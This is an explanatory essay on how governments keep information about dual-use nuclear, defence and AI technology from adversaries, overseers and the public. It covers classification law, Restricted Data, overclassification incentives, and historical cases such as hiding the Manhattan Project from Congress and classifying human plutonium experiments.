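# Government Secrecy About Dual-Use Technology: Keeping Information from Adversaries and from Domestic Oversight

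## Three audiences for a secret: adversaries, overseers and the public

Governments keep some information about technology secret so that it cannot help an enemy. Much of it concerns dual-use technology, which has civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or attacks. Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs rely on the same physics. Dangerous pathogens that laboratories grow to develop vaccines could also be used as weapons. Software that finds flaws in computer networks can help people repair those flaws or exploit them, as can advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models with cyber skills.

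An adversary here is a foreign state, group or person who would use the information to cause harm. A government can rarely keep a fact from its adversaries alone, because it does not know who all of them are and anything that circulates freely will eventually reach them. Officials therefore choose a limited circle of people who may know and exclude everyone else. Most of the people excluded are harmless, but some are overseers, domestic bodies entitled to check the executive or a developer, such as a regulator, a legislative committee, a court or an inspector general (an official who audits an agency from within). Secrecy aimed at a foreign enemy can leave both overseers and the general public as ignorant as the enemy.

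### How a government limits who may know

Classification is the formal decision to keep information secret because its release would damage national security. The main US rules are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification from inside the National Archives, confirms in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that these rules remain in force. An official may classify information, at one of three levels, only if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall under a listed subject, such as weapons systems, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, programmes for safeguarding nuclear facilities, or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure.

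Three conditions then govern access. The person must hold a clearance, which is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and must have a need to know. Need to know limits cleared people to the information their task requires, so two officials with the same clearance may see different files. Obama's order defines it as "a determination within the executive branch" that the recipient requires the information for a lawful governmental function. This is awkward for overseers, because the branch they are examining decides whether they need the evidence.

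Agencies can restrict what even the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, may see. They run special access programmes, which have stricter entry rules than the level of classification would normally require. For the most sensitive of these, an agency head may limit ISOO's access to its director. If an agency thinks a category of information is too dangerous to show ISOO at all, it can ask the President to refuse access, and ISOO cannot see the information while the request is pending.

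Congress can respond to executive secrecy by passing laws that require the executive to report to it, as it has for offensive cyber operations and the use of military force. But the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, writing in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, doubts that the usual checks work well on classified matters, because congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. She argues that even officials acting in good faith are prone to sloppiness and groupthink when they work in secret, and that outsiders with a different mission are more likely to catch the resulting mistakes. She also sees foreign allies, state governments and technology companies as possible checks, since they sometimes already know the secret because the government needs their cooperation.

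### One flaw, three decisions

A hypothetical example shows why it matters to distinguish the audiences. Suppose an engineer at a nuclear power station discovers that a sequence of commands makes the control system show normal cooling when cooling has stopped. Twelve other stations use the same system, and the repair will take six months.

Adversaries must not learn the sequence. For now, they should not learn the name of the control system either, because a capable attacker who knew which product to study might find the sequence without help.

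The nuclear regulator needs the whole technical account, including the sequence of commands, because it has to judge whether the proposed repair works and whether the other twelve stations can safely run in the meantime. A note that reports "an issue with instrumentation" would not be enough for either judgment. A legislative committee could do its work with less detail, because it would want to know how long the operator waited before reporting the discovery and whether the regulator then acted promptly. The exact commands would not help it answer either question.

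Members of the public who live near the station have an interest in knowing that a safety system is faulty, that the regulator knows, and when the repair will be finished. The government might tell them this immediately, although even a brief announcement gives an attacker a reason to look for the fault. It could publish a fuller account after the repair. The commands might have to stay secret for longer if reactors abroad still run the old software.

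Here one fact has led to three decisions, each with its own considerations. Whether to withhold it from the adversary depends on what the adversary could do with it. Whether to tell the regulator depends on what the regulator needs and whether it can keep a confidence. Deciding whether to tell the public means weighing what citizens could do with the information, whether to protect themselves or to judge their government, against what the adversary would learn at the same time. An official who asks only whether release would help an adversary, and withholds the entire file because it would, also keeps the information from the regulator without having decided to do so. Critics of secrecy can make the reverse mistake and treat a good argument for telling the regulator as an argument for telling the public.

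The example becomes harder if an intelligence agency found the flaw and a hostile state's military installations use the same control system. The agency may then want to keep the flaw open as a way in. If it told the regulator, the regulator would properly order a repair, and the manufacturer would send the repair to all its customers, closing the way in. The agency therefore has a reason to stay silent even if it trusts the regulator to keep a secret.

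### Publication reaches adversaries, and confidential disclosure need not

A government cannot publish information to its own citizens alone. Under the United States Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal records, subject to listed exemptions, and a document released to one requester is in practice available to everyone. Courts have therefore held that the government generally cannot invoke an exemption for information that has officially entered the public domain, because the exemption no longer serves a purpose, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004). A later edition keeps the rule. Publication is also hard to undo. President Obama's classification order allows officials to reclassify released information only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it.

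According to the 2004 guide, however, an agency that shares information outside the executive branch can normally still withhold it from the public if it had a legitimate purpose for sharing it and restricted further circulation. Courts have applied this to information given to congressional committees and, with proper controls, to state law enforcement officials. FOIA also treats legislators as a separate audience. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* notes that an agency may not use a FOIA exemption to refuse information to Congress, though other law, such as executive privilege (the President's claim to keep certain communications confidential), may still prevent disclosure.

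So the argument that "if we tell them, the enemy will know" is very strong against publication and much weaker against a confidential briefing. A briefing still carries some risk, because each additional recipient might leak, lose a laptop or take a bribe. Cleared oversight, in which overseers get access to the secret and must keep it, also has a democratic drawback, because a committee cannot explain to voters what it found. The public still has to rely on trust, though trusting the overseers may be better than trusting the officials.

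Partial release falls between full publication and a confidential briefing. Under FOIA case law, an agency that has published general information about a subject may still withhold the specifics. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, published its findings about the weak safeguards of AI platforms but withheld the methods its investigators had used to get past them, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Partial release has a limit, since pieces of information that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. Obama's order therefore permits officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

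### What kinds of thing governments keep secret

The case for secrecy is usually strongest for technical details, because an adversary can use them directly and most citizens cannot. Such details include a weapon design, a method for making a pathogen more dangerous or the command sequence in the reactor example.

Test results are a more mixed case, because the same result can be useful to the public and to an adversary. A report that a safety barrier failed under a certain load warns the neighbours but also informs a saboteur. In some industries the second effect hardly matters. The United States government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, contrasted this with the government's AI testing centre, which has stopped publishing its research. Semafor's *The White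 House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that secret tests of cars or medicines would inspire no confidence, but argues that knowing early what AI models can do in cyber attack and defence could give the government a strategic advantage worth keeping private. The comparison with cars does seem to fail for those capabilities, because a hostile state learns very little from a crash test but a good deal from a list of the networks that a model can break into. The comparison holds better for tests of whether a model obeys its operators.

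A report on an accident or near miss can reveal a weakness to an adversary, but it can also reveal negligence, and the official who decides whether to classify it may be the person it would embarrass. President Obama's executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce because an outsider cannot easily tell a bad motive from a good one without seeing the report.

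Governments can hide rules as well as facts, including the criteria, procedures or legal authority behind officials' decisions. People subject to secret rules cannot know how to comply or whether officials are applying the rules evenly. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) cites export controls as proof that a government can publish its rules while keeping its technical methods secret. For decades the United States published the thresholds above which it controlled encryption or computing hardware, such as a key length in bits, so that companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its methods of assessment classified. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the same reasoning to the unpublished 2026 framework for testing AI models. It accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker but sees no justification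 for hiding definitions and criteria. One objection is that a published threshold lets people stay just beneath it. That is a reason to choose thresholds carefully and may justify withholding some criteria, but it hardly justifies hiding which law gives officials their authority.

A government can also hide the existence of a programme. This does more to disable oversight than hiding anything else about it, since nobody can request a file or call a hearing about an activity they have never heard of. Such secrecy is sometimes justified. For example, a hostile state would change its codes if it learned of a programme to read its communications. A milder form is secrecy about who takes part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that, under the 2026 framework, neither the government nor the companies have to disclose whether a company submitted to a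 review.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a federal commission on secrecy in the 1990s, described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know rather than how they behave. Citizens can read ordinary regulations, but with secrecy, as Moynihan (1997) told the Senate in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated". He reported roughly 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995 alone. His commission's report, *Secrecy*, attributed several harms to excessive secrecy, and they fall on different people: policymakers lack information, nobody holds the government to account, and the public cannot hold an informed debate. Moynihan called secrecy "at times terribly necessary" and did not want to abolish it, but he thought a smaller body of secrets would be easier to protect.

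### State secrecy and commercial secrecy

Companies also hide designs and processes from competitors, because these are worth money only as long as competitors lack them. A company decides what to hide, needs no finding about national security, and can usually publish whenever it likes. State secrecy rests on an official's judgement about harm to the nation, and the people it binds cannot waive it. Obama's order separates the two kinds of secrecy in principle. Officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and they may not classify anything in order to restrain competition. FOIA likewise has one exemption for properly classified information and another for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release most information in the second category without authority.

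As a result, a private laboratory may hold information as dangerous as any government secret without being subject to the classification order. Other laws, particularly nuclear law, may apply, but the order itself does not require the laboratory to guard the information or show it to an overseer.

When private companies build the technology and the government tests or buys it, both government classification and commercial confidentiality can apply. Work done under government contract can become classified, and information that a company hands over for inspection comes with conditions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the AI testing framework, provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and for confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms for the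 developers who submit them. Commercial terms can also keep information from the public without classification. The government's earlier agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did not provide for public transparency.

An overseer needs different means to overcome the two barriers, national security and trade secrecy. In the reactor example, a clearance would let the regulator's inspectors read the intelligence agency's file on the flaw, but it would not oblige the manufacturer to hand over its source code. The regulator needs a legal power to demand the code, or a term in the operating licence that requires the manufacturer to provide it. A member of the public who requests the same records may overcome the national security claim and still be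 refused on grounds of trade secrecy.

Two developments have made the question current in 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House has declined to produce key documents about its AI testing framework after a FOIA lawsuit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes statements by members of the incoming congressional majorities, who are promising to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

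## How nuclear and defence information becomes classified

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than governments. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish how many new neutrons each split releases. Enough neutrons would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb, and Szilard did not want physicists in Nazi Germany to learn this from a journal. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and Enrico Fermi then released their own results.

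A second attempt in 1940 worked better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back anything sensitive. Authors kept their claim to priority because the journal recorded the date their paper arrived. Fermi and Szilard also withheld their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this hindered them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had vanished from the journals, inferred that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

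By then the US Army was taking over the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, divided it into compartments and wanted each worker to know only what the job required. This limited what any one spy could steal, but it also hid dangers from the workers. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that officers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. The plant was storing uranium unsafely, and the staff could correct this only after the Army let Feynman explain the physics. The Army also withheld information about the project from nearly all members of Congress.

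### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army published an account of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, soon known as the Smyth Report, explained the physics of fission, the methods the project had tried for enriching uranium, and the reactors that made plutonium. Smyth left out most of the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium, as well as implosion, which set off the Nagasaki bomb by squeezing its plutonium core.

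Smyth wrote in the preface to his report that citizens could decide nuclear policy wisely only if they were informed. Groves had a different reason for publishing it. Thousands of scientists and engineers were about to go home and talk. They could discuss anything in the report but nothing else, which helped Groves keep the rest secret.

The Soviet government had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in print by early 1946, in an edition of about 30,000 copies. The report confirmed which methods had worked on an industrial scale, which probably saved Soviet planners some time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a much more detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but very few people were allowed to see his material, whereas Soviet managers could show the report to any engineer. The report's first printing also included a remark about a fission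 product that "poisoned" the reactors, and the editors only marked it as important by cutting it from the later commercial edition. According to Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who studied the Soviet programme, the Russian translators noticed the cut and put the remark back.

### Restricted Data: secret without anyone's decision

Congress put nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The drafters added the strict secrecy provisions late, soon after news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of atomic espionage. Legislators also doubted that the existing espionage law was strong enough.

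The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. Its 1954 successor defines the category as "all data" concerning three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Data on these subjects stays in the category unless the government declassifies it or formally removes it.

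Suppose a physicist at a private university, who has never worked for the government, thinks of a better way to compress a bomb's core. On the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. No official has to find that their release would cause damage, or even know that they exist. If the Department of Energy, the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, later reviews the notes, it only recognises a status they already had. Anyone who wants to see them needs one of the department's own clearances, Q or L, and a need to know. The secrecy lasts indefinitely unless the government acts to end it.

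Nuclear weapons information can be secret by law even when someone works it out from public sources. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public literature. It first gave them Q clearances, because the law would make their own ideas secret. The laboratory's experts judged the resulting design credible.

By design, the Commission could remove information from Restricted Data but could not add to it. Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, cited this limit to reassure colleagues who feared that officials would keep widening the crime. The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for disclosure with intent to injure the United States, and Congress did not remove that penalty until 1969. McMahon and his colleagues probably did not expect the category to cover the ideas of private citizens. No court has settled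 whether the Constitution permits that, and the one direct test, *United States v. Progressive* in 1979, ended without a ruling.

Taken literally, the third subject would make most of reactor engineering secret. The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private companies, and the government has since declassified nearly all civilian reactor engineering. It has also relaxed the rule for some new methods of separating isotopes, which researchers may work on openly until a method shows a reasonable potential for producing useful quantities of material. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move facts about the military use of weapons, such as explosive yields and storage locations, out of Restricted Data and into a category misleadingly named Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret.

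### Classification by executive order

Presidents have set the rules for almost all other national security information by executive order, and this information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Under President Obama's 2009 order, that official must hold original classification authority, the power to declare something secret for the first time. Only the President, the Vice President and people appointed by them or their delegates hold it. There were 1,661 such appointments across 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

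If the information meets the order's tests of subject and damage, the official picks a level based on how severe the damage would be. Information is Confidential if its release would cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The order does not define those words much further. The official also sets a date or event for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away. Under the order, the official must not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it should be classified.

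Most classified documents are produced through derivative classification. An official first decides which facts about a programme are secret and at what level. This decision goes into a classification guide. Any cleared employee who later uses those facts in a report, slide or email must copy the marking across, but does not have to judge again whether disclosure would cause harm. Agencies were using more than two thousand guides when President Obama signed his 2009 order on classification, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

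ISOO examined nine classification guides in fiscal year 2024 and found fault with all but one. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left the decision to the user. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

The order's ban on using classification as a cover-up applies to both original and derivative classification. But the ban depends on the classifier's purpose, and a derivative classifier who copies a marking in good faith has no improper purpose, even if the original official did. People who have all obeyed the rules can therefore extend the cover-up to hundreds of later documents. Training is also patchy. ISOO found that one agency's course for derivative classifiers omitted required material on the order's prohibitions.

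President Biden's National Security Council staff began a review in 2022 to overhaul the classification rules, but it had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office issued new procedures under the existing executive order for the panel that hears classification appeals, and no replacement order had appeared by early December. A president could replace the order at any time by signing a new one, whereas changing the definition of Restricted Data would take an act of Congress.

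### Labels below classification, and programmes above it

Much of the information that regulators can see and the public cannot is unclassified. The main nuclear example is Safeguards Information, a category Congress created in 1980 for details of how licensed nuclear sites protect themselves, such as guard deployments, alarm layouts and security plans. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and plant staff can use it without security clearances, though they must pass a background check and have a need to know. The public cannot get it through FOIA, because a statute requires the Commission to withhold it. This arrangement works fairly well because it gives the regulator full access while keeping the details from would-be saboteurs, but it also prevents nearby residents from judging whether the guards are adequate.

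Other labels had no such basis in law. The Department of Energy stamped documents "Official Use Only" when it thought a FOIA exemption might cover them. Other agencies used "For Official Use Only" and many similar phrases, each with its own rules. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace these labels with one system, controlled unclassified information (CUI), which covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect.

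Agencies have been slow to adopt the CUI program. Only about half had completed their CUI policies by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO's figures, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish in December 2029. Old labels remain in use. When auditors searched the shared Google Drive of the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, they found 116 sensitive files open to every user in the agency. An intruder with one stolen password might have been able to read them, even if they were labeled to keep them from the public. More than half concerned physical security, and some gave details of building vulnerabilities. About a third still carried "for official use only" or a variant, as FedScoop's *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive* reported.

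A controlled unclassified information (CUI) marking governs how employees handle a document. An agency cannot refuse a Freedom of Information Act request because of the marking alone and must still cite one of the act's exemptions. The Pentagon wants to change this for its own records, and in July 2026 it asked Congress to let the defence secretary withhold CUI, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. This could allow it to withhold a wide range of records without finding that their release would damage national security, as classification requires. The executive branch is also bringing the two systems closer together. Since 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office has issued its guidance on classified information and CUI in a single series, reasoning that both have national security implications.

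Only a few senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, can create special access programmes. Even people with a Top Secret clearance cannot join one unless they are on its access list. Some of the Pentagon's programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning that their existence is itself secret. For the most sensitive, the defence secretary may waive the normal written report to congressional committees and inform only their senior members.

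### How much the government classifies

Official counts of classification activity measure different things, and the government has stopped publishing the most useful ones. Agencies reported 2,030,770 original classification decisions for fiscal year 1987, according to ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President*, and 351,150 for 2004, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. The figure for 2016 was 39,240, the lowest since records began in 1980. The number of officials with original classification authority also fell, from 6,721 in 1987 to 4,007 in 2004 and to 1,661 appointments in 2024.

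The fall in original decisions does not show that the government now keeps few secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) welcomed the 2016 figure but warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. One original decision can classify a single fact or an entire weapons programme. Derivative decisions, meanwhile, rose from 15.3 million in 2004 to about 49 million in 2017. ISOO acknowledged in its report for 2016 that agencies estimated the derivative counts from samples and struggled to do so accurately, and some of the growth probably reflects the spread of email on classified networks. The office has published no government-wide count for any year after 2017.

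The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that about 5.1 million people, including contractors, were eligible for access to classified information in October 2013, and about 4 million in October 2017.

The costs are less clear. The National Archives put the cost of the classification system at more than $18.39 billion for 2017. Agencies reported that investigating people who need clearances cost $1.5 billion in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) could not tell whether the spending had really changed that much or only the accounting had.

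Estimates of how much of this secrecy is unnecessary are matters of opinion. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2004 that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be. Both knew the material well, but neither had reviewed a representative sample. ISOO's inspections do not provide a better estimate. In fiscal year 2024 its inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they checked, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which has little to do with whether the contents deserved protection.

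In October 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained of "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems" and ordered a trial of AI tools to help officials classify information more consistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

### Why officials classify too much

Officials can lose their clearance and career, and possibly go to prison, for releasing harmful information, but they usually face no consequences for withholding information that is harmless. The order allows agencies to punish people who knowingly or negligently classify information in violation of its terms, but agencies very rarely do.

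A simple model shows how strongly an official's personal incentives can favour secrecy. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a document does harm, *L* the official's personal loss if it does, and *c* the official's personal loss from withholding a harmless document. A self-interested official will withhold the document whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *L*). If *L* is a hundred times *c*, the official will withhold anything with more than about a 1% chance of doing harm. The national interest might justify an even stricter threshold for a bomb design, but it would justify a far looser one for a report on cost overruns. The official's threshold hardly changes between them because it depends on the consequences for the official rather than for the country.

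Officials have other reasons to classify information. Copying a marking is quicker than arguing that a paragraph is harmless, which may also need another agency's consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 opinion piece, notes that the CIA often blocks documents that the State Department was ready to release. Secrecy can also give an office influence over others in government who need the information it controls.

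This caution is defensible because an agency can always declassify information later but cannot take back a release, and a junior official rarely knows what an adversary already has and could combine with the new fact. That justifies some bias towards secrecy at the start. It is a weaker reason to keep a secret for decades, because it depends on someone reviewing the decision later. More than 1,200 cases are waiting before the appeals panel, over half of them because an agency missed its deadline for responding. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gives the example of the 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of the intelligence reports that presidents received before the attacks. The summary was still secret more than two decades later, against the Commission's wishes, and the board, an official advisory body, has pressed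 for its release. Board members also argue that overclassification harms security directly, because it slows the sharing of intelligence among people who need it.

### Two attempts at reform in the 1990s

The end of the Cold War made it easier to argue for keeping fewer secrets. In its unanimous 1997 report, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Moynihan, mainly proposed that Congress write the rules of classification into law. Officials could then classify information only where there was a demonstrable need, and presidents could not rewrite the standard alone. A Senate bill along these lines never passed. Defenders of the existing system argued that the President needs flexibility to fulfil the duty to protect national security, and that a statute would invite judges to second-guess decisions they are poorly placed to make. The Commission also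 wanted a national centre to coordinate declassification, which the government created under Obama's 2009 order.

In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary launched what became known as the Openness Initiative without waiting for legislation. She began by disclosing 204 previously unannounced underground nuclear tests. The Department of Energy later published the size and history of the national plutonium stockpile, along with records of radiation experiments on people. O'Leary argued that communities near weapons plants needed the facts to judge their own safety, and that the United States could hardly ask Russia to account for its plutonium while hiding its own. The department then reviewed its entire nuclear classification policy, aiming to keep fewer secrets and protect them better.

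Critics in Congress and the weapons laboratories thought some technical releases went too far. They said that one fact about materials or weapon physics might be harmless, but that a new nuclear state could combine several and avoid false starts. The department's reviewers had considered this risk for each fact they released, though the critics could fairly answer that nobody can prove a disclosure was harmless. It is difficult to identify a foreign weapons programme known to have gained from the initiative, but such a programme would have no reason to disclose that it had.

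The best-documented mistakes came from bulk declassification. In 1995 President Clinton ordered the automatic declassification of most records more than 25 years old, and agencies began to open them in bulk. Restricted Data was exempt, but some of it was scattered through files from other departments whose reviewers did not recognise it, and it became public. Congress responded in 1998 with the Kyl–Lott amendment, which requires reviewers to check historical records page by page for nuclear secrets, unless the files are highly unlikely to contain any. This reduced the chance of another mistaken release but also delayed the opening of many diplomatic and military files that contained no nuclear secrets.

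## Nuclear and defence cases in which secrecy reached beyond the adversary

Historians can now read many of the files that governments closed in the 1940s and 1950s and compare them with the reasons officials gave for closing them. In five well-documented cases from those decades, the secrecy also kept information from people at home, including legislators, judges, hospital patients and farmers.

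These cases are well known largely because the secrecy was later discredited. A secret that protected the country and harmed nobody rarely leads to a lawsuit, an inquiry or a book. The five cases can therefore help explain how secrecy comes to keep information from domestic audiences as well as adversaries, but not how often this happens.

### The Manhattan Project and Congress

President Roosevelt approved the full-scale bomb programme in December 1942. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan itemised about $500 million, and the eventual cost was more than $2 billion. Only Congress could provide that money, and the War Department did not want to tell Congress what it was for.

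The War Department hid spending on the bomb inside large accounts with dull names. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told his superior, Henry Stimson, in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) that the money came from funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production". Patterson supervised that account himself. In closed sessions, he and General George Marshall told a House subcommittee that a secret project needed part of the money, without saying what it was. Congress authorised $800 million for the bomb in 1944 without realising it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

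Seven members of Congress knew more, including House Speaker Sam Rayburn, according to the podcast *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024). Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June. The seven came from both parties and agreed to help pass the funding without a debate.

Other members of Congress could see that a very large project was under way. It employed about 120,000 people, and constituents were telling their representatives about waste and expensive housing. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, wanted to send a party to the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. Truman learned what the project was only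 after he became President on Roosevelt's death.

In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military appropriations, told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson answered that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that eminent scientists and capable companies stood behind it. As a compromise, two of Engel's colleagues suggested showing him roughly how much had been spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this to Stimson because he thought it would satisfy Engel for the time being. He also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen visit the main sites. That May, five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel, toured Oak Ridge.

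By the summer of 1945, Soviet physicists had a description of the atomic bomb, while most members of Congress did not know that it existed. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the main histories of the subject. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage the test would have come in 1951 or 1952. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they were given, but he accepts that the spies' information greatly reduced uncertainty.

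*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also claims that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding domestic oversight than about stopping spies. Some evidence supports this: General Groves feared that Congress would cut off his funding or subject him to hostile investigations after the war, and he later testified that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. But it is unclear whether hiding the project from Congress took effort away from catching spies, and the essay presents this only as a possibility. It also blames the failure to stop spies on the rivalry between the FBI and army intelligence, and on many good physicists' sympathy for the Soviet Union.

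### Was it right to exclude Congress?

The strongest argument for excluding Congress is that revealing the project's existence would itself have been dangerous. Overseers can often learn the outline of a programme without its details, but here an enemy could have learned a good deal from the outline alone. Flerov had inferred the existence of an American bomb project just from the absence of papers in journals. A public request for $2 billion to process uranium would have revealed to Germany that American scientists expected a bomb to work, and for most of the war the Allies did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb research.

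Congress was also badly equipped to keep such a secret. It had more than 500 members, no intelligence committees and hardly any cleared staff, and it normally debated spending in public. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because Japanese depth charges exploded too close to the surface, and newspapers printed it. The admiral in charge of the Pacific submarines believed that the disclosure led to the loss of ten boats and 800 men, although nobody has been able to confirm his figures.

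The loss of oversight was limited compared with these risks. Leaders of both parties had consented, and the secrecy ended with the war. Congress then openly debated who should control atomic energy. Groves (1945) predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb would end the war sooner and save American lives. If that was a reasonable belief, a long fight over funding might have done far more harm than a delay in telling Congress.

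This is a good argument for hiding the project's purpose, particularly in 1942 and 1943. It had weakened by the end of 1944, when Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. It also does little to justify hiding the cost of roads and housing from Engel, since Patterson was willing to reveal that cost once Engel threatened to make trouble. The seven informed leaders could provide little oversight because they had no staff to check what the Army told them.

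### The memorandum of April 1947 on human experiments

By April 1947, doctors working for the bomb project had injected plutonium into seventeen hospital patients. They wanted to measure how quickly the body gets rid of it so they could set safe limits for workers. They did not expect the patients to benefit, and they left no record of consent that the government could rely on.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, one of the project's medical officers, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because the rules of the time allowed it. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's files on 1 January 1947, and within two months one of its declassification officers advised against release because he feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring. On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general policy, instructing officials to mark as Secret any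 document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The instruction, reproduced in *U.S. AEC document* (2012), exempted treatments meant to help the patient. Haywood also ordered a check on whether copies had already reached the Department of Commerce or other outside agencies, so the secrecy was aimed at other parts of the government as well as the public.

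When the memorandum came out, Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported that officials had said for decades that they kept such work secret only to protect national security. By then, President Clinton had appointed outside experts to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Its final report, the *ACHRE Report* (1995), concluded that the Commission had kept the wartime experiments secret because it was concerned about public opinion and lawsuits. At the same time, the Commission was publicly declaring that secrecy should be limited to what national security required.

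The committee had good evidence for its finding about motive. In July 1947 the directors of two research divisions at Argonne National Laboratory thought that declassifying the reports would not harm the national interest. According to *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the committee's report, the Commission still refused because the patients had received the material for reasons other than treatment. Public relations and insurance officials kept reviewing medical research papers before release until at least 1949.

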